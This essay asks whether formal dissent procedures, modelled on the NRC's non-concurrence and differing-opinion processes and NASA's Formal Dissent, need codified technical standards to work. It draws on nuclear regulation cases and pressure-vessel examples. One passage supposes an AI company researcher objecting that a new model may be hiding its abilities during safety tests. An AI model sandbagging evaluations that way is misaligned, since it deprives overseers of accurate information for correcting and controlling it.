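# Whether formal dissent mechanisms need a codified technical standard to adjudicate against

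## How formal dissent works in nuclear regulation and spaceflight

A formal dissent mechanism gives staff the right to file a disagreement, protects them from retaliation, and requires a named person to decide and give reasons. Two US agencies publish detailed rules for theirs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear reactors, has one procedure for draft decisions and another for decisions it has already issued. NASA has a procedure called Formal Dissent, which it runs through engineers, safety specialists and medical officers outside project management. Both agencies worry that an engineer far below senior management may know that something is wrong and may have good reasons to keep quiet.

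An AI company could copy either procedure now, but it is less clear whether the copy would work. When engineers at the NRC or NASA disagree, they can often turn to a codified technical standard, which is a written requirement, set before the dispute, that anyone can use to check a design or decision. People who work on AI safety disagree about what the dangers are, so it matters whether dissent mechanisms need such a standard to work.

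Formal dissent processes have much the same parts everywhere. People have a right to file an objection, with limits on who may file, when, and about what. Rules forbid punishing the filer, who has somewhere to complain if a manager does it anyway. A reviewer studies the objection, and a decision-maker answers it. These are often different people, because those with time to study a technical question seldom have authority over the outcome. The filer can appeal the answer to someone higher up. The objection and the answer are kept together in a record so that later readers can see who knew what.

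### One objection at the NRC

Suppose the owner of a nuclear plant asks to inspect some cooling-water pipes every four years instead of every two. NRC staff draft an approval, but one engineer on the review thinks it relies on a corrosion estimate that is too low.

Two management directives lay out what the engineer can do: NRC (2020) covers draft documents and NRC (2023) covers positions the agency has already adopted. Under both, the engineer normally has to start by talking, with a supervisor or with the managers responsible for the draft. These conversations have no deadline, and nobody has to track them or keep notes. Nearly everything ends there. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), the agency makes thousands of decisions a year and staff use the formal procedures about ten times or fewer. (The same article covers a March 2026 revision,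 which added a safety screening and much shorter deadlines.)

If discussion fails and the draft approval begins circulating for signatures, a stage NRC staff call concurrence, the engineer can refuse to concur and file a non-concurrence. The document's author, anyone on the concurrence list, and anyone assigned to contribute text or review it have the right to file. Other employees who think the draft is wrong need a manager's permission, and contractors cannot use the procedure.

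The engineer fills out a non-concurrence form, giving the reasons for the objection, its bearing on the agency's mission, and what the agency should do instead. The engineer's supervisor reads the form and may join the non-concurrence. The form then goes to an approver, normally the senior executive above the manager who will sign the document. The approver either appoints a coordinator or takes on that role. If the engineer has asked for a written evaluation, the coordinator works with the engineer to agree on a summary of the issues, consults the other people involved with the document, and writes an answer detailed enough for an independent reader to follow. Everyone on the concurrence list then receives the package again with the objection included, and anyone who had already agreed can withdraw their agreement.

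The document normally has to wait for a reply to the engineer's objection, but once the approver has signed the form, the manager can issue it even if the engineer still disagrees. In rare cases, the manager can sign the document before the reply is ready, after coordinating with the director of the Office of Enforcement, which runs the dissent program. Either way, the engineer has to carry out any work that follows from the decision.

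Staff may also dissent less visibly by asking to come off the concurrence list, which removes their names from the document. The supervisor must still tell the signer about the disagreement, but no one has to give the staff member a formal answer.

If the approval goes out, the engineer faces an established agency position and can challenge it by filing a differing professional opinion. Contractors and nearly all employees can file one, whether or not they worked on the document, and even if they lost a non-concurrence on the same point. Employees can prepare the filing during working hours. Filers must identify the agency's position and where it appears, explain what is wrong with it, and describe what would happen if the agency did nothing. They also rate the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low, and may list people they would like on the review panel.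 The program does not accept anonymous filings, but someone who wants confidentiality can ask a manager to submit the opinion for them.

The program manager and the director of the Office of Enforcement screen each filing. They reject personnel grievances, allegations of misconduct, matters already before the Commission (the appointees who head the agency), and old issues raised again without significant new information. The program manager may also try to settle the dispute quickly by having the filer meet with the official who would eventually decide it. If they reach an agreement and the filer withdraws, the case closes. Otherwise it goes to a panel.

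The panel normally has three members. Four people have a say in choosing them: the program manager, the director of the Office of Enforcement, the official who will decide the case, and the filer. If the filer has offered names, one member should come from that list. The chair must be a senior executive or senior-level adviser, normally from an office other than the one handling the case, and can never be the filer's boss or the boss's boss. Members should have no authority over the filer and, as far as possible, should have had no part in forming the disputed position. The Executive Director for Operations, who heads the agency's staff, must approve any departure from these rules.

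The panel writes a summary of the issues, gets the filer's agreement to it, and reviews only those issues. Members read records and interview anyone they choose. They can consult standing committees such as the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards and, for very specialized questions, organizations outside the agency, such as a national laboratory. They should disregard the filer's qualifications and possible motives. Their report contains conclusions and recommendations, which do not bind the decision-maker.

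The person who decides the case is normally the director of the office that produced the disputed document, or the regional administrator if it came from one of the agency's regions. Either can delegate the case to a deputy. This means the head of the office that took the position decides whether it was wrong, after helping to choose the panel. But the filer also receives the panel's report, and so can see if the director rejects it. The director must also give a rationale that an independent reader could understand.

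An employee who is still unsatisfied has 15 business days to appeal, but contractors cannot appeal. The case goes to the Executive Director for Operations, or to the Commission if the office involved reports directly to it. The filer should focus on technical flaws in the decision, and the original decision-maker responds with a written statement of views. Whoever hears the appeal decides how to review it, does not need to convene a second panel, and makes the final decision. Before the 2026 revision, the NRC aimed to rule on an opinion within 135 business days and an appeal within 77, so a case that used every stage could take about ten months within these targets.

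In these steps, the agency asks for a thorough and impartial review by people with the right knowledge, but it doesn't specify what the panel should measure the corrosion estimate against. The directive is therefore a procedural standard, a written rule that sets out how people must examine a question but leaves the answer open. The engineer, the panel and the office director have to supply the technical basis themselves, from the regulations, the engineering codes and the chemistry of corrosion.

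The NRC protects employees who use either procedure from reprisal, which includes harassment, intimidation, retaliation and discrimination by managers or peers. Supervisors may not hold a filing against an employee in a performance appraisal. An employee who suffers reprisal can go to the agency's inspector general or the US Office of Special Counsel, or file a grievance. Supervisors may still pursue an unrelated personnel action against someone who has filed, which leaves some room for argument about what counts as "unrelated".

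The NRC keeps the file on a differing professional opinion for 30 years. The file contains the original filing, the panel's report, the decision and any appeal. Filers can ask for it to be made public, but managers decide. When staff send the Commission a document with a dissent attached, they must enclose the file so that commissioners see the objection along with the recommendation. In a September 2026 letter from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur asked the NRC about its wholesale rewriting of its regulations. They requested, among many other things, every non-concurrence and differing professional opinion on the changes, together with management's responses. Legislators can use these records to see where staff thought a new rule went wrong, even when the agency rejected the dissent.

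### How a dissent climbs at NASA

NASA's procedure has no panel. A dissent goes up through the agency's managers, and the people who help it along are called technical authorities.

NASA's technical authority arrangements date from the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, which broke up on re-entry in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. The investigation board recommended an independent engineering authority that would own the shuttle's technical requirements and every waiver of them. Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023), a seminar at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, describes NASA's response. NASA first planned a system of warrant holders, individuals with agency-level authority independent of the programs. It then moved toward a system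 closer to Goddard's existing one, in which engineering and safety staff have their own funding and reporting lines alongside project management. NASA applied the idea to all its programs, not only the shuttle.

NASA now has three technical authorities: Engineering, Safety and Mission Assurance, and Health and Medical. Their power is delegated from the Administrator, who heads the agency. For engineering at Goddard, it passes through the associate administrator, NASA's chief engineer, the center director and several layers of engineering managers to the lead systems engineer on a single project. That engineer works with the project manager every day but exercises technical authority on behalf of people who do not run the project. When lead engineers use this authority to give a direction, they should pass on the judgment of the engineering community, even if it differs from their own.

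Under NASA's governance handbook (NASA, 2020), the technical authorities rule on requests for waivers from the "technical baseline", roughly the technical requirements in their care. They also run the dissent process for disputes about that baseline. The project manager remains ultimately responsible for the project's safety and success.

NASA team members assessing a decision can agree, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and raise a Formal Dissent. To qualify as a Formal Dissent, the disagreement must be substantive, and the dissenter must judge that the decision is not in NASA's best interest and that the matter is important enough for higher managers to review promptly. The dissenter must also explicitly request the formal process and have a clear and sound rationale, not just vague or unyielding opposition. The dissent can concern technical, programmatic, or institutional matters,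 and the dissenter does not have to show that anyone has broken a requirement.

An engineer at Goddard who thinks a spacecraft's emergency mode will drain its batteries, for example, first tells the project's lead for that discipline, the mission systems engineer, or the head of the engineer's branch. A safety issue can start with the project's safety officer, and a medical one starts with the center's chief medical officer. The two sides then work out which facts they agree on, and each writes down its position, reasons, recommendation and view of the risks. They present this jointly to the next level of management, which decides.

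If the engineer is unhappy with the outcome, or with how the managers handled the dispute, it goes up another level, and can go as far as the Administrator. A center director who thinks the matter is urgent can request a faster hearing at any level. Officials who overrule a decision from below, or who disagree with a dissent still moving up, must explain their reasons to the person who raised the dissent and to the managers above them.

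Hyde and colleagues expect the technical authorities to start work before anyone files a dissent, by seeking out people who may disagree with a decision, trying to resolve the difference within the project, and warning the project manager that a dissent may be coming. After a filing, the authorities guide the dissenter through the process, make sure the data arrive in time, and see to the documentation at the end. NASA forbids retribution against dissenters.

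The Goddard presenters also call disagreement that goes wrong "churn". Sometimes a person holds up the project by threatening to file a formal dissent. Sometimes a dissenter appeals as high as seemed necessary, loses, and still will not accept the risk. Most often, they found, the program has decided to accept a risk, but the argument continues unresolved because nobody has filed a dissent.

According to Hyde and colleagues, the *Columbia* investigation board wanted NASA to set up something similar to the Navy's arrangements for submarine and reactor safety. Naval Reactors, the organization responsible for the reactors in US submarines and aircraft carriers, expects managers to seek out disagreement, whereas much of the formal process at the NRC and NASA begins only when someone files a dissent. The board's 2003 report says that Naval Reactors' leaders encourage minority opinions and bad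 news, and keep reminding people that when nobody offers a minority opinion, management is responsible for critical examination.

### The argument from codified standards

In the pipe example, the engineer and the office director disagree about a corrosion rate, but they share inspection rules, an engineering code that sets a minimum wall thickness, and a long history of measurements on steel in water. A panel can calculate how thin the wall will be after four years, compare the figure with the requirement, and show the losing side the calculation. This is adjudication, which means deciding a dispute by reasons that both sides can inspect, rather than by rank, vote or bargaining. The argument for a codified standard is that without the thickness requirement and the knowledge of corrosion, the same three panel members would have only two opinions to consider.

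A researcher at an AI company might use the same procedure to file a dissent, on the ground that a new model may be concealing some of its abilities during safety tests. Colleagues might reply that the test results have an innocent explanation. Nobody could look up how much concealment is acceptable, and the two sides might not even agree on what counts as concealment. The company would have promised to protect the researcher and answer the objection, but its decision-makers could not tell whether the objection was valid.

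If many such objections arrive and most seem to come to nothing, managers may stop acting on any of them. Dissent becomes noise when decision-makers ignore it because they cannot tell it apart from false alarms. Managers may instead be afraid to overrule an objection they cannot refute, and hold the release back until the researcher gives in. The dissent is then a veto, meaning that it stops a decision, by formal power or by delay, whether or not the objection is correct.

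Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The dissent processes in nuclear regulation and spaceflight settle technical disputes well.
2. They do so because a codified technical standard exists. Regulations, design codes and accepted physics let a reviewer check which side is right.
3. AI safety has no such standard, since its experts disagree about the hazards themselves.
4. Without a standard, protected dissent becomes either noise or a veto.

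If all four premises are true, an AI company could adopt the NRC's directive word for word and still have no way to settle disputes raised under it. The argument depends heavily on the word "because" in the second premise. Someone could agree that the NRC settles disputes well and has plenty of written standards, but still think it succeeds mostly because of the panel, the written reasons or the appeal.

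## What a codified technical standard does in a dispute

The minimum wall thickness that the NRC engineer and the office director both use is about as simple as a codified technical standard gets. Many standards in nuclear regulation are harder to apply. Some contain no numbers, and others only specify a calculation method.

### Kinds of standard

A prescriptive rule fixes a limit directly. US reactors must have an emergency system to cool the fuel if the main coolant leaks out, and the federal regulation *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* (eCFR) sets the limits for it. In accident calculations, the cladding (the metal tubes around the fuel) must not get hotter than 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C), and oxidation must not use up more than 17% of its thickness at any point.

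A design code collects many such rules, with formulas, for a whole class of equipment. The NRC makes parts of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' boiler and pressure vessel code binding on reactors. For ordinary industrial cylinders, the society's code gives the minimum wall thickness as

t = PR / (SE − 0.6P)

where P is the internal pressure, R the inside radius, S the stress the code allows in the metal, and E a factor of at most 1 for the quality of the welds. A reviewer who doubts the designer's figure can redo the sum.

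A numerical risk criterion limits how much harm people may face but leaves the choice of design open. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the public's radiation dose from a nuclear site. According to the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the target combines a framework for tolerable risk with the assumption that any dose, however small, adds risk in proportion to its size. On the usual estimate of a 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert, 0.02 millisieverts carries a one in a million risk. The government thinks the target is too cautious because the average person in the UK receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources.

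A goal-based duty states an aim and leaves people to find the means. British employers must protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", which safety specialists usually express as keeping risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains the courts' test, which dates from a 1949 coal-mining case, in *ALARP "at a glance"*. An employer must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The nearest American phrase is "adequate protection" of the public, to which the regulations attach no number. The NRC normally has to justify the cost of imposing a new requirement on an existing plant, but not if the plant needs the change for adequate protection.

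An accepted scientific method governs how people produce evidence. The cooling regulation requires an "evaluation model", the set of computer programs, equations, assumptions and input values used to predict what a reactor will do in a leak. Plant owners must compare the model with experiments, estimate the uncertainty in its results, and show a high probability that the cladding stays within the limits. They can instead build the model from a list of required and acceptable features in an appendix to the regulations.

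Procedural standards include the NRC's dissent directives and its quality assurance rules. The quality assurance rules require someone other than the original designer to check a safety-related design, but the design can still be wrong after that check.

One regulation can mix several of these. The cooling regulation's 2,200 °F limit appears a few lines above a requirement that the core's long-term temperature stay at an "acceptably low value". Two engineers could agree that a calculated peak of 2,150 °F meets the limit but still disagree about what "acceptably low" means.

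### Rules, standards and when they get their content

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow calls a law a rule if lawmakers give it content before people act, and a standard if a judge or official supplies the content afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. Despite its name, a codified technical standard can be either. The 2,200 °F limit is a rule in Kaplow's sense, while ALARP is a standard.

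Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when the law's content is worked out, which is separate from how detailed the law is. This leads to an economic argument that rules take more work to write, because someone has to work out the answer for cases that may never come up. Standards take more work to use, because people have to guess what an official will decide, and the official has to work out each case afresh. Writing a rule is therefore worth the effort when similar cases recur often, as with corroding steel pipes. It makes less sense for a type of failure that engineers have seen once or only imagined.

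Regulators often define a standard gradually, as they apply it. HSE inspectors decide most ALARP questions by looking at "good practice", meaning control measures that HSE, after discussions with employers, trade unions and others, has recognized as satisfying the law. Once HSE has recognized a practice, inspectors don't have to start from the meaning of "reasonable" every time, and much of the argument with an employer is about whether the practice is relevant and how well the employer has applied it.

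Governments also try to replace or define open-ended duties. US nuclear facilities must keep radiation doses below fixed limits and, within those limits, "as low as reasonably achievable". *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety practice* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the NRC wants to keep the limits but replace the open-ended duty with a graded set of actions. In *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026), the radiation health physicist Emily Caffrey says the duty was a fair idea but created ambiguity and pushed companies into ever stricter precautions. The UK government has promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, because no law currently does. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that some of the government's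 planned clarifications of risk were more than 90 days late by late September 2026.

### Four functions in a dispute

When two engineers disagree, a codified technical standard can define the question, determine what evidence counts, assign the burden of proof (which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive), and limit the decision-maker's discretion. The argument that dissent mechanisms need such a standard is much stronger if nothing else can do these things.

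A codified standard fixes the question in dispute. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller defines adjudication by its guarantee that each side can present proofs and reasoned arguments. This only works if both sides are arguing about the same thing. Fuller describes a will that left a collection of paintings to two museums "in equal shares" without saying how to divide them. A museum that gets the Renoir may want the Cézanne less and another painting more, so every allocation affects the rest, and a judge would have "no clear issue" to hear argument on.

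A procedure can do part of what a codified standard does. An NRC panel, for example, agrees with the filer on a written summary of the issues. That may be enough if the question is factual, such as how fast a pipe is corroding. But if the filer asks whether inspecting the pipe every four years is safe enough, the panel also needs a threshold for acceptable safety, which the summary can't provide.

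Under the cooling regulation, an error in a plant owner's evaluation model is significant if it changes the calculated peak temperature by more than 50 °F, and an owner who finds such an error has 30 days to report it. A dissenter who finds a mistake in the model therefore knows how large it must be to matter. Scientists can set a similar standard without a regulation by agreeing in advance on a test and on which results would change their minds. But they need to cooperate, and someone who expects to lose can refuse the test or find fault with it later.

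A law can assign the burden of proof without any technical content. Under the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, an employer accused of failing to do what was reasonably practicable must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. According to Hansard (1975), the record of Parliament, an MP asked the government to move this burden to the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused, saying that employers would already have considered what was practicable as part of their duty. Technical guidance can also adjust the burden. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) explains that an employer who follows an Approved Code of Practice has done enough on the matters the code covers, while an employer who ignores it must show that it met the law in some other way.

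An AI company that writes a burden of proof into its release policy must also decide what the burdened side has to prove. If the company had to prove a model "safe" without a defined level of safety, it could never finish proving it, and any dissent would become a veto. If the dissenter had to prove the model "dangerous" without a defined level of danger, managers could dismiss every filing.

The best argument for a technical standard is that it limits discretion. An official who would accept 2,250 °F cannot do so without an exemption or a new regulation. Written reasons and appeals also restrain officials, but less tightly, because a competent official can usually give a respectable justification for either answer when the test is "acceptably low". Even a precise rule leaves some choices to the people applying it. Under the eCFR text, for example, the NRC's director of reactor regulation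 "may" restrict a reactor whose cooling calculations fall short of the required method. Adding standards also does not always reduce the need for someone to decide. Several British regulators, each with its own requirements, can have a say over one nuclear project, and the UK government plans a Nuclear Commission to rule when they can't agree.

### One pressure vessel, four disputes

How much a standard helps also depends on what people disagree about. A code might require a wall at least 20 mm thick for a steel cylinder that is 2 meters across and holds gas at 2.4 megapascals, about 24 times atmospheric pressure. The stress around the wall is roughly the pressure times the radius divided by the thickness, so at 20 mm it is 2.4 × 1,000 / 20 = 120 megapascals. If the steel begins to deform permanently at 240 megapascals, the safety factor is two.

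Suppose a code requires a vessel's wall to be at least 20 mm thick. An inspector measures 19.7 mm near the base and files a dissent against keeping the vessel in service, but the manager has a reading of 20.2 mm from the same spot. This is a conformity dispute, a disagreement about whether something meets an agreed requirement. They clean the surface, calibrate the gauge on a block of known thickness, and measure again. If the gauge is accurate to 0.1 mm and reads 19.7, the vessel fails, regardless of the manager's seniority. A reading of exactly 20.0 would not settle the dispute, because the true thickness could be 19.9 or 20.1. They would then need a rule, in the code or elsewhere, on who bears the burden of proof.

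Suppose instead that the thin spot is on the short neck where a pipe joins the vessel. The code covers "the vessel wall". The inspector thinks this includes the neck and the manager thinks it doesn't. This is an applicability dispute, a disagreement about whether a requirement covers the case or how to read it. The code helps because they can look up its definitions and consider the limit's purpose. The neck has a radius of only 150 mm, so the stress there is about 18 megapascals, and 3 mm of steel would keep it down to 120. The people who wrote the code are therefore very unlikely to have wanted 20 mm there to limit stress. But the inspector can reply that they wrote no exception for necks, and that the simple formula leaves out the loads the pipe puts on the neck, so someone still has to choose a reading.

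Courts have similar trouble with ALARP. *A proportionate approach to health safety risk*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, quotes a judge who thought the gross-disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on a law that requires only what is reasonably practicable. If the judge is right, inspectors have been asking employers for more than the statute requires.

Now suppose every reading on the vessel is 21 mm, so it complies, but the inspector still objects. The code's 20 mm limit is based on the strength of the steel at room temperature, but this vessel runs at 350 °C, where the steel deforms at 160 megapascals. The stress at 21 mm is 114 megapascals, so the safety factor is 1.4. A factor of two would require 30 mm. This is an adequacy dispute, in which people disagree about whether the requirement itself is good enough, so the manager cannot answer the inspector by pointing to the 20 mm limit.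 The code is still some help, because the limit was evidently meant to provide a factor of two. But the manager may think 1.4 is plenty for a vessel with good pressure controls, and they would have to argue that on other grounds.

The NRC can treat this kind of challenge as a petition to change its rules. Mark Edward Leyse petitioned the agency over the 2,200 °F limit, arguing that experiments on bundles of fuel rods showed the cooling rules were not cautious enough. The agency combined two of his petitions in October 2010 and denied them more than ten years later (NRC, 2021).

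Finally, the inspector may think that everyone is worrying about the wrong thing. This is a hazard dispute, a disagreement about whether a danger exists, how it would arise or how likely it is. The gas contains hydrogen, which can get into steel and crack it at stresses well below those that would deform it. The inspector puts the chance of a sudden rupture at 1 in 100 a year. Colleagues believe that hydrogen does no damage under these conditions, and put the chance at 1 in a million. Measuring the wall again won't narrow this 10,000-fold difference.

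New knowledge about a hazard can also cast doubt on an existing limit. NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014) proposed replacing the cladding limits because researchers had found new ways for cladding to become brittle during a leak. In *Draft Final Rule*, McCree (2016) asked the commissioners to approve a final version. In July 2026, the regulation still had the old 2,200 °F and 17% limits.

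### The case that a standard is necessary

A reviewer asked to settle the argument about hydrogen would hear the reasons for 1 in 100 and for one in a million, then pick one of them or something in between. This is a third opinion, and it prevails because of the reviewer's position. The reviewer can write out reasons, but the inspector had done that too. When the dispute was about a 20 mm limit, the losing side could check the result with the gauge. Here the reviewer can only replace the dissenter's judgment with another, and a dissenter who suspects that the company wanted this answer all along has no way to check whether that is true.

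Fuller gives this argument some philosophical support. Someone who claims a right, rather than begging or threatening, asserts that there is "some principle or standard" by which others can test the claim. A dissenter without such a principle or standard is only making a request, which managers can turn down.

But a principle is much less than a codified technical standard. Fuller also discusses a court that finds a railway negligent for not building an underpass at a crossing. He worries that the court cannot see how its decision would affect all the other crossings on the line. He does not object that negligence is too vague to argue about, and he thinks courts can adapt their principles as new cases come up.

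When a new technology has no established good practice, HSE inspectors expect the owner to follow whatever existing practice fits, and then ask what more the owner could do. If the answer is unclear, they use "first principles" and compare the risk with the cost of reducing it. Suppose a £1 million lining would keep the hydrogen out of the vessel's steel, the vessel has 20 years left to run, and a rupture would kill ten people, with each death counted as a loss of £2 million. On the inspector's estimate, the chance of a rupture over 20 years is about 18%, so the lining is worth about £3.6 million and the owner must install it. On the colleagues' estimate, the lining is worth £400, so spending £1 million on it would be grossly disproportionate.

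The two sides still disagree about hydrogen, but their question is now much narrower. Suppose they treat a cost of more than ten times the benefit as grossly disproportionate. (HSE has no fixed figure, and allows a larger disproportion when the risk is larger.) The owner can then refuse the lining only if the chance of a rupture is below about 1 in 4,000 a year. The inspector and the colleagues no longer have to defend their respective estimates of 1 in 100 and 1 in a million. If the evidence doesn't show whether the chance is above or below 1 in 4,000, the owner has to pay for the lining, because the burden of proof is on the owner.

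This only works if people can defend at least a rough estimate of the probability. If nobody can, the burden of proof decides every case, and an inspector can get a lining installed just by describing a serious enough accident.

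## When a written standard exists, does it settle the dispute?

Nobody in the pressure vessel example had a launch date to meet or the power to grant an exception. In real disputes somebody usually has both, which makes it harder to tell whether a written requirement decided the matter or just gave people something to argue about. The argument's first two premises, that dissent processes settle disputes well and that codified standards are the reason, depend on the requirement having decided the matter.

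### The NRC's record

The NRC has examined its own dissent process repeatedly, and many of the people who used it were unimpressed. The harshest examination is the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2000), from a time when staff had to file an informal "view" before they could file a formal opinion. Auditors interviewed 27 people who had filed one or the other. Of the 21 who judged the program's effectiveness, 11 thought it was ineffective. Only nine of the 27 believed the agency had directly addressed their issue, but 18 said they would use the program again.

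Formal opinions took about 200 days on average, excluding one case that took five years and another still open after six. With both included, the average is over 900 days. Sixteen of the 27 filers thought that people who file suffer some form of retaliation.

The auditors also described a case in which the panel members all reported to a director who disagreed with the filer. That panel ruled against the filer, but a second panel, whose members did not report to the director, reversed the decision. The regulations and the physics were presumably the same both times, so the choice of panel seems to have mattered more than the standard.

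William Travers, then head of the agency's staff, objected to the auditors' use of the word "resolve". He replied that the process "is about disclosure, not about consensus", and that the agency should judge it by whether disclosure was accurate, complete and timely. This is a reasonable aim, but it is not the one in the first premise. If Travers was right, people who praise the NRC for settling technical disputes are crediting it with something its managers weren't trying to do.

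Two years later, a panel of five managers and a union representative reviewed all 47 case files since 1994 and interviewed 19 filers and reviewers. In its report, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Differing Professional Views or Opinions* (2002), the panel broadly agreed with the auditors about how well the process worked. It also found that six filers had received adequate recognition, while seven others deserved recognition for their filings but had received none. Two of those seven had improved regulatory decisions, so the process did sometimes catch mistakes, even though many of its users disliked it.

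Fear of reprisal has eased since then but has not gone away. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) includes a redacted internal study of the subject. The share of employees who thought it was safe to speak up at the agency rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015. About a third still believed that using the formal procedures harms a career, and about half didn't know whether it does. Around 62% said they would be willing to use the procedures. The study's data did not show conclusively that reprisal was pervasive.

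The redactions hid the answers of people who had filed opinions. Dave Lochbaum, who followed the NRC for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, published the missing page in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018). He calculated from the percentages that about nine filers had answered a survey in 2013. Everyone who answered in 2016 reported a negative consequence, but there may have been only one respondent. The agency later told Congress, in its *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations*, that it was acting on seven of the study's nine suggestions, including a neutral way to investigate claims of retaliation.

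The most recent of these reviews, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), shows why the process is so hard to fix. Harrison gathered more than 400 concerns from interviews, surveys and written comments. People who had filed were mostly worried about effectiveness, while the officials who decided their cases were mostly worried about efficiency. Harrison wanted to let officials use smaller panels, or none if an earlier review had already dealt thoroughly with the same issue. The concern about efficiency has persisted. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank that promotes advanced reactors, wants the NRC to hear differing views without spending disproportionate resources on them.

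The number of filings doesn't show much either way. In another *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), the NRC counted 13 non-concurrences and one differing professional opinion in 2015, then 16 and 11 in 2017. Harrison points out that such numbers can rise or fall for good reasons or bad ones. The managers Harrison interviewed largely agreed that they would keep both procedures even if no filing ever changed a decision, because they valued giving staff a formal answer.

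The first premise is therefore weaker than it sounds. Supporting it would require checking whether panels reached the right technical answers. The 2002 panel did consider whether each case had closed reasonably, but most of this evidence is about how long filers waited and how they felt afterwards.

### A dissenter who won on the rules

In June 2017, NRC inspectors visited the Cooper nuclear plant in Nebraska and later reported five violations. An NRC staff member filed a differing professional opinion arguing that the agency had been too strict, because no regulation required what the inspectors wanted. *Obstruction of Injustice* (Lochbaum, 2018) describes the panel's assessment of that opinion.

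The panel upheld one of the five violations, over the monitoring of emergency diesel generators, and disagreed with the inspectors at least in part on the other four. The inspectors had cited the plant's owner under a quality assurance rule for not promptly spotting adverse trends in equipment problems, but the panel found that the rule did not require monitoring trends. The inspectors had also cited the owner for failing to report a safety hazard, but the owner had reported it on time under a different rule, and the regulations do not require a duplicate report.

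This is close to the argument's account of how a standard works. Anyone can check whether the regulation includes a duty to monitor trends, and the inspectors' seniority does not affect the answer.

Even so, the rules were less clear than the panel's findings suggest, and the panel itself recommended that the agency clarify several of them. *Plans for Addressing Recommendations from Differing Professional Opinion DPO-2017-010* (Nieh, 2019) set out how the NRC's reactor office would respond. One open question was whether everything in a plant's own program for fixing problems counts as a legal requirement. Although NRC inspectors had been applying these rules at plants nationwide, the agency still had to consult its lawyers about what one of them covered.

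### Eighteen criticisms and a lost case

The dissenter at Palo Verde, a nuclear plant in Arizona, had more written guidance to cite but lost. On December 15, 2016, one of the two emergency diesel generators at the plant's Unit 3 broke down during a test. These generators power safety equipment if the plant loses outside electricity. The license allowed the reactor to run for 10 days with one generator out of service, but repairs would take much longer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says it approved two emergency amendments, which extended the limit first to 21 days and then to 62. Randazzo (2017) reported in the *Arizona Republic* that the reactor ran for 57 days with the generator out.

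Troy Pruett, who oversaw the NRC's resident inspectors at Palo Verde and other plants in the region, filed two differing professional opinions against the approvals. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) goes through the 18 observations in the panel's report, many of which support Pruett. Under NRC guidance, staff were not even supposed to review a request to run for more than 14 days with a generator out, but they had approved 62 days without explaining why they set the guidance aside. The owner's risk calculation assumed that no other safety equipment would be out of service during that time, contrary to the guidance on such calculations. Nobody at the NRC had independently checked the owner's risk figures before the first approval.

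The panel also looked at a 2015 request from the D.C. Cook plant to run for up to 65 days with a generator out of service. It found no discernible difference between that request and Palo Verde's. The staff had cited the same guidance to refuse Cook and approve Palo Verde. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, counted four NRC decisions that contradicted the Palo Verde approval.

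A majority of the panel nevertheless concluded that the staff had been right to approve the amendments. Lochbaum could not understand how, and noted that NRC management had picked three of the four members.

There is a less sinister explanation. Pruett had shown that the staff departed from their guidance, but such guidance does not bind the agency, and the panel wanted staff to document and justify departures, not stop making them. The 10-day limit did bind the owner, but the NRC can amend a license. So Pruett could win most of the points about how the staff reached the decision and still lose on whether the reactor was safe enough to run. Both explanations fit the facts. Under either, the owner had to ask permission because of the written limits, but whether to grant it was still a matter of judgment.

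### Sorting the cases

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Publicly Available-NCPs and DPOs Issued Between 1/1/09-11/9/20* lists 29 differing professional opinions by title, without outcomes. The titles are too short to sort reliably, but they cover a wide range. One opinion is about whether a requirement applied. In the NRC's *DPO Case File for DPO-2010-001 (Public)*, four employees disagree with the agency's lawyers about whether a request needed an environmental assessment. NRC staff evidently argue about physical hazards too, despite the agency's many written codes. At least four other titles concern flooding at one plant, earthquakes at another, how often fires start, and the decay of a material in spent fuel casks.

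The same list has eight non-concurrences from 2016 and 2017 on documents adopting one standard change to reactor licenses at eight different plants. A decision about the first plant seems to have done little to settle the dispute at the next.

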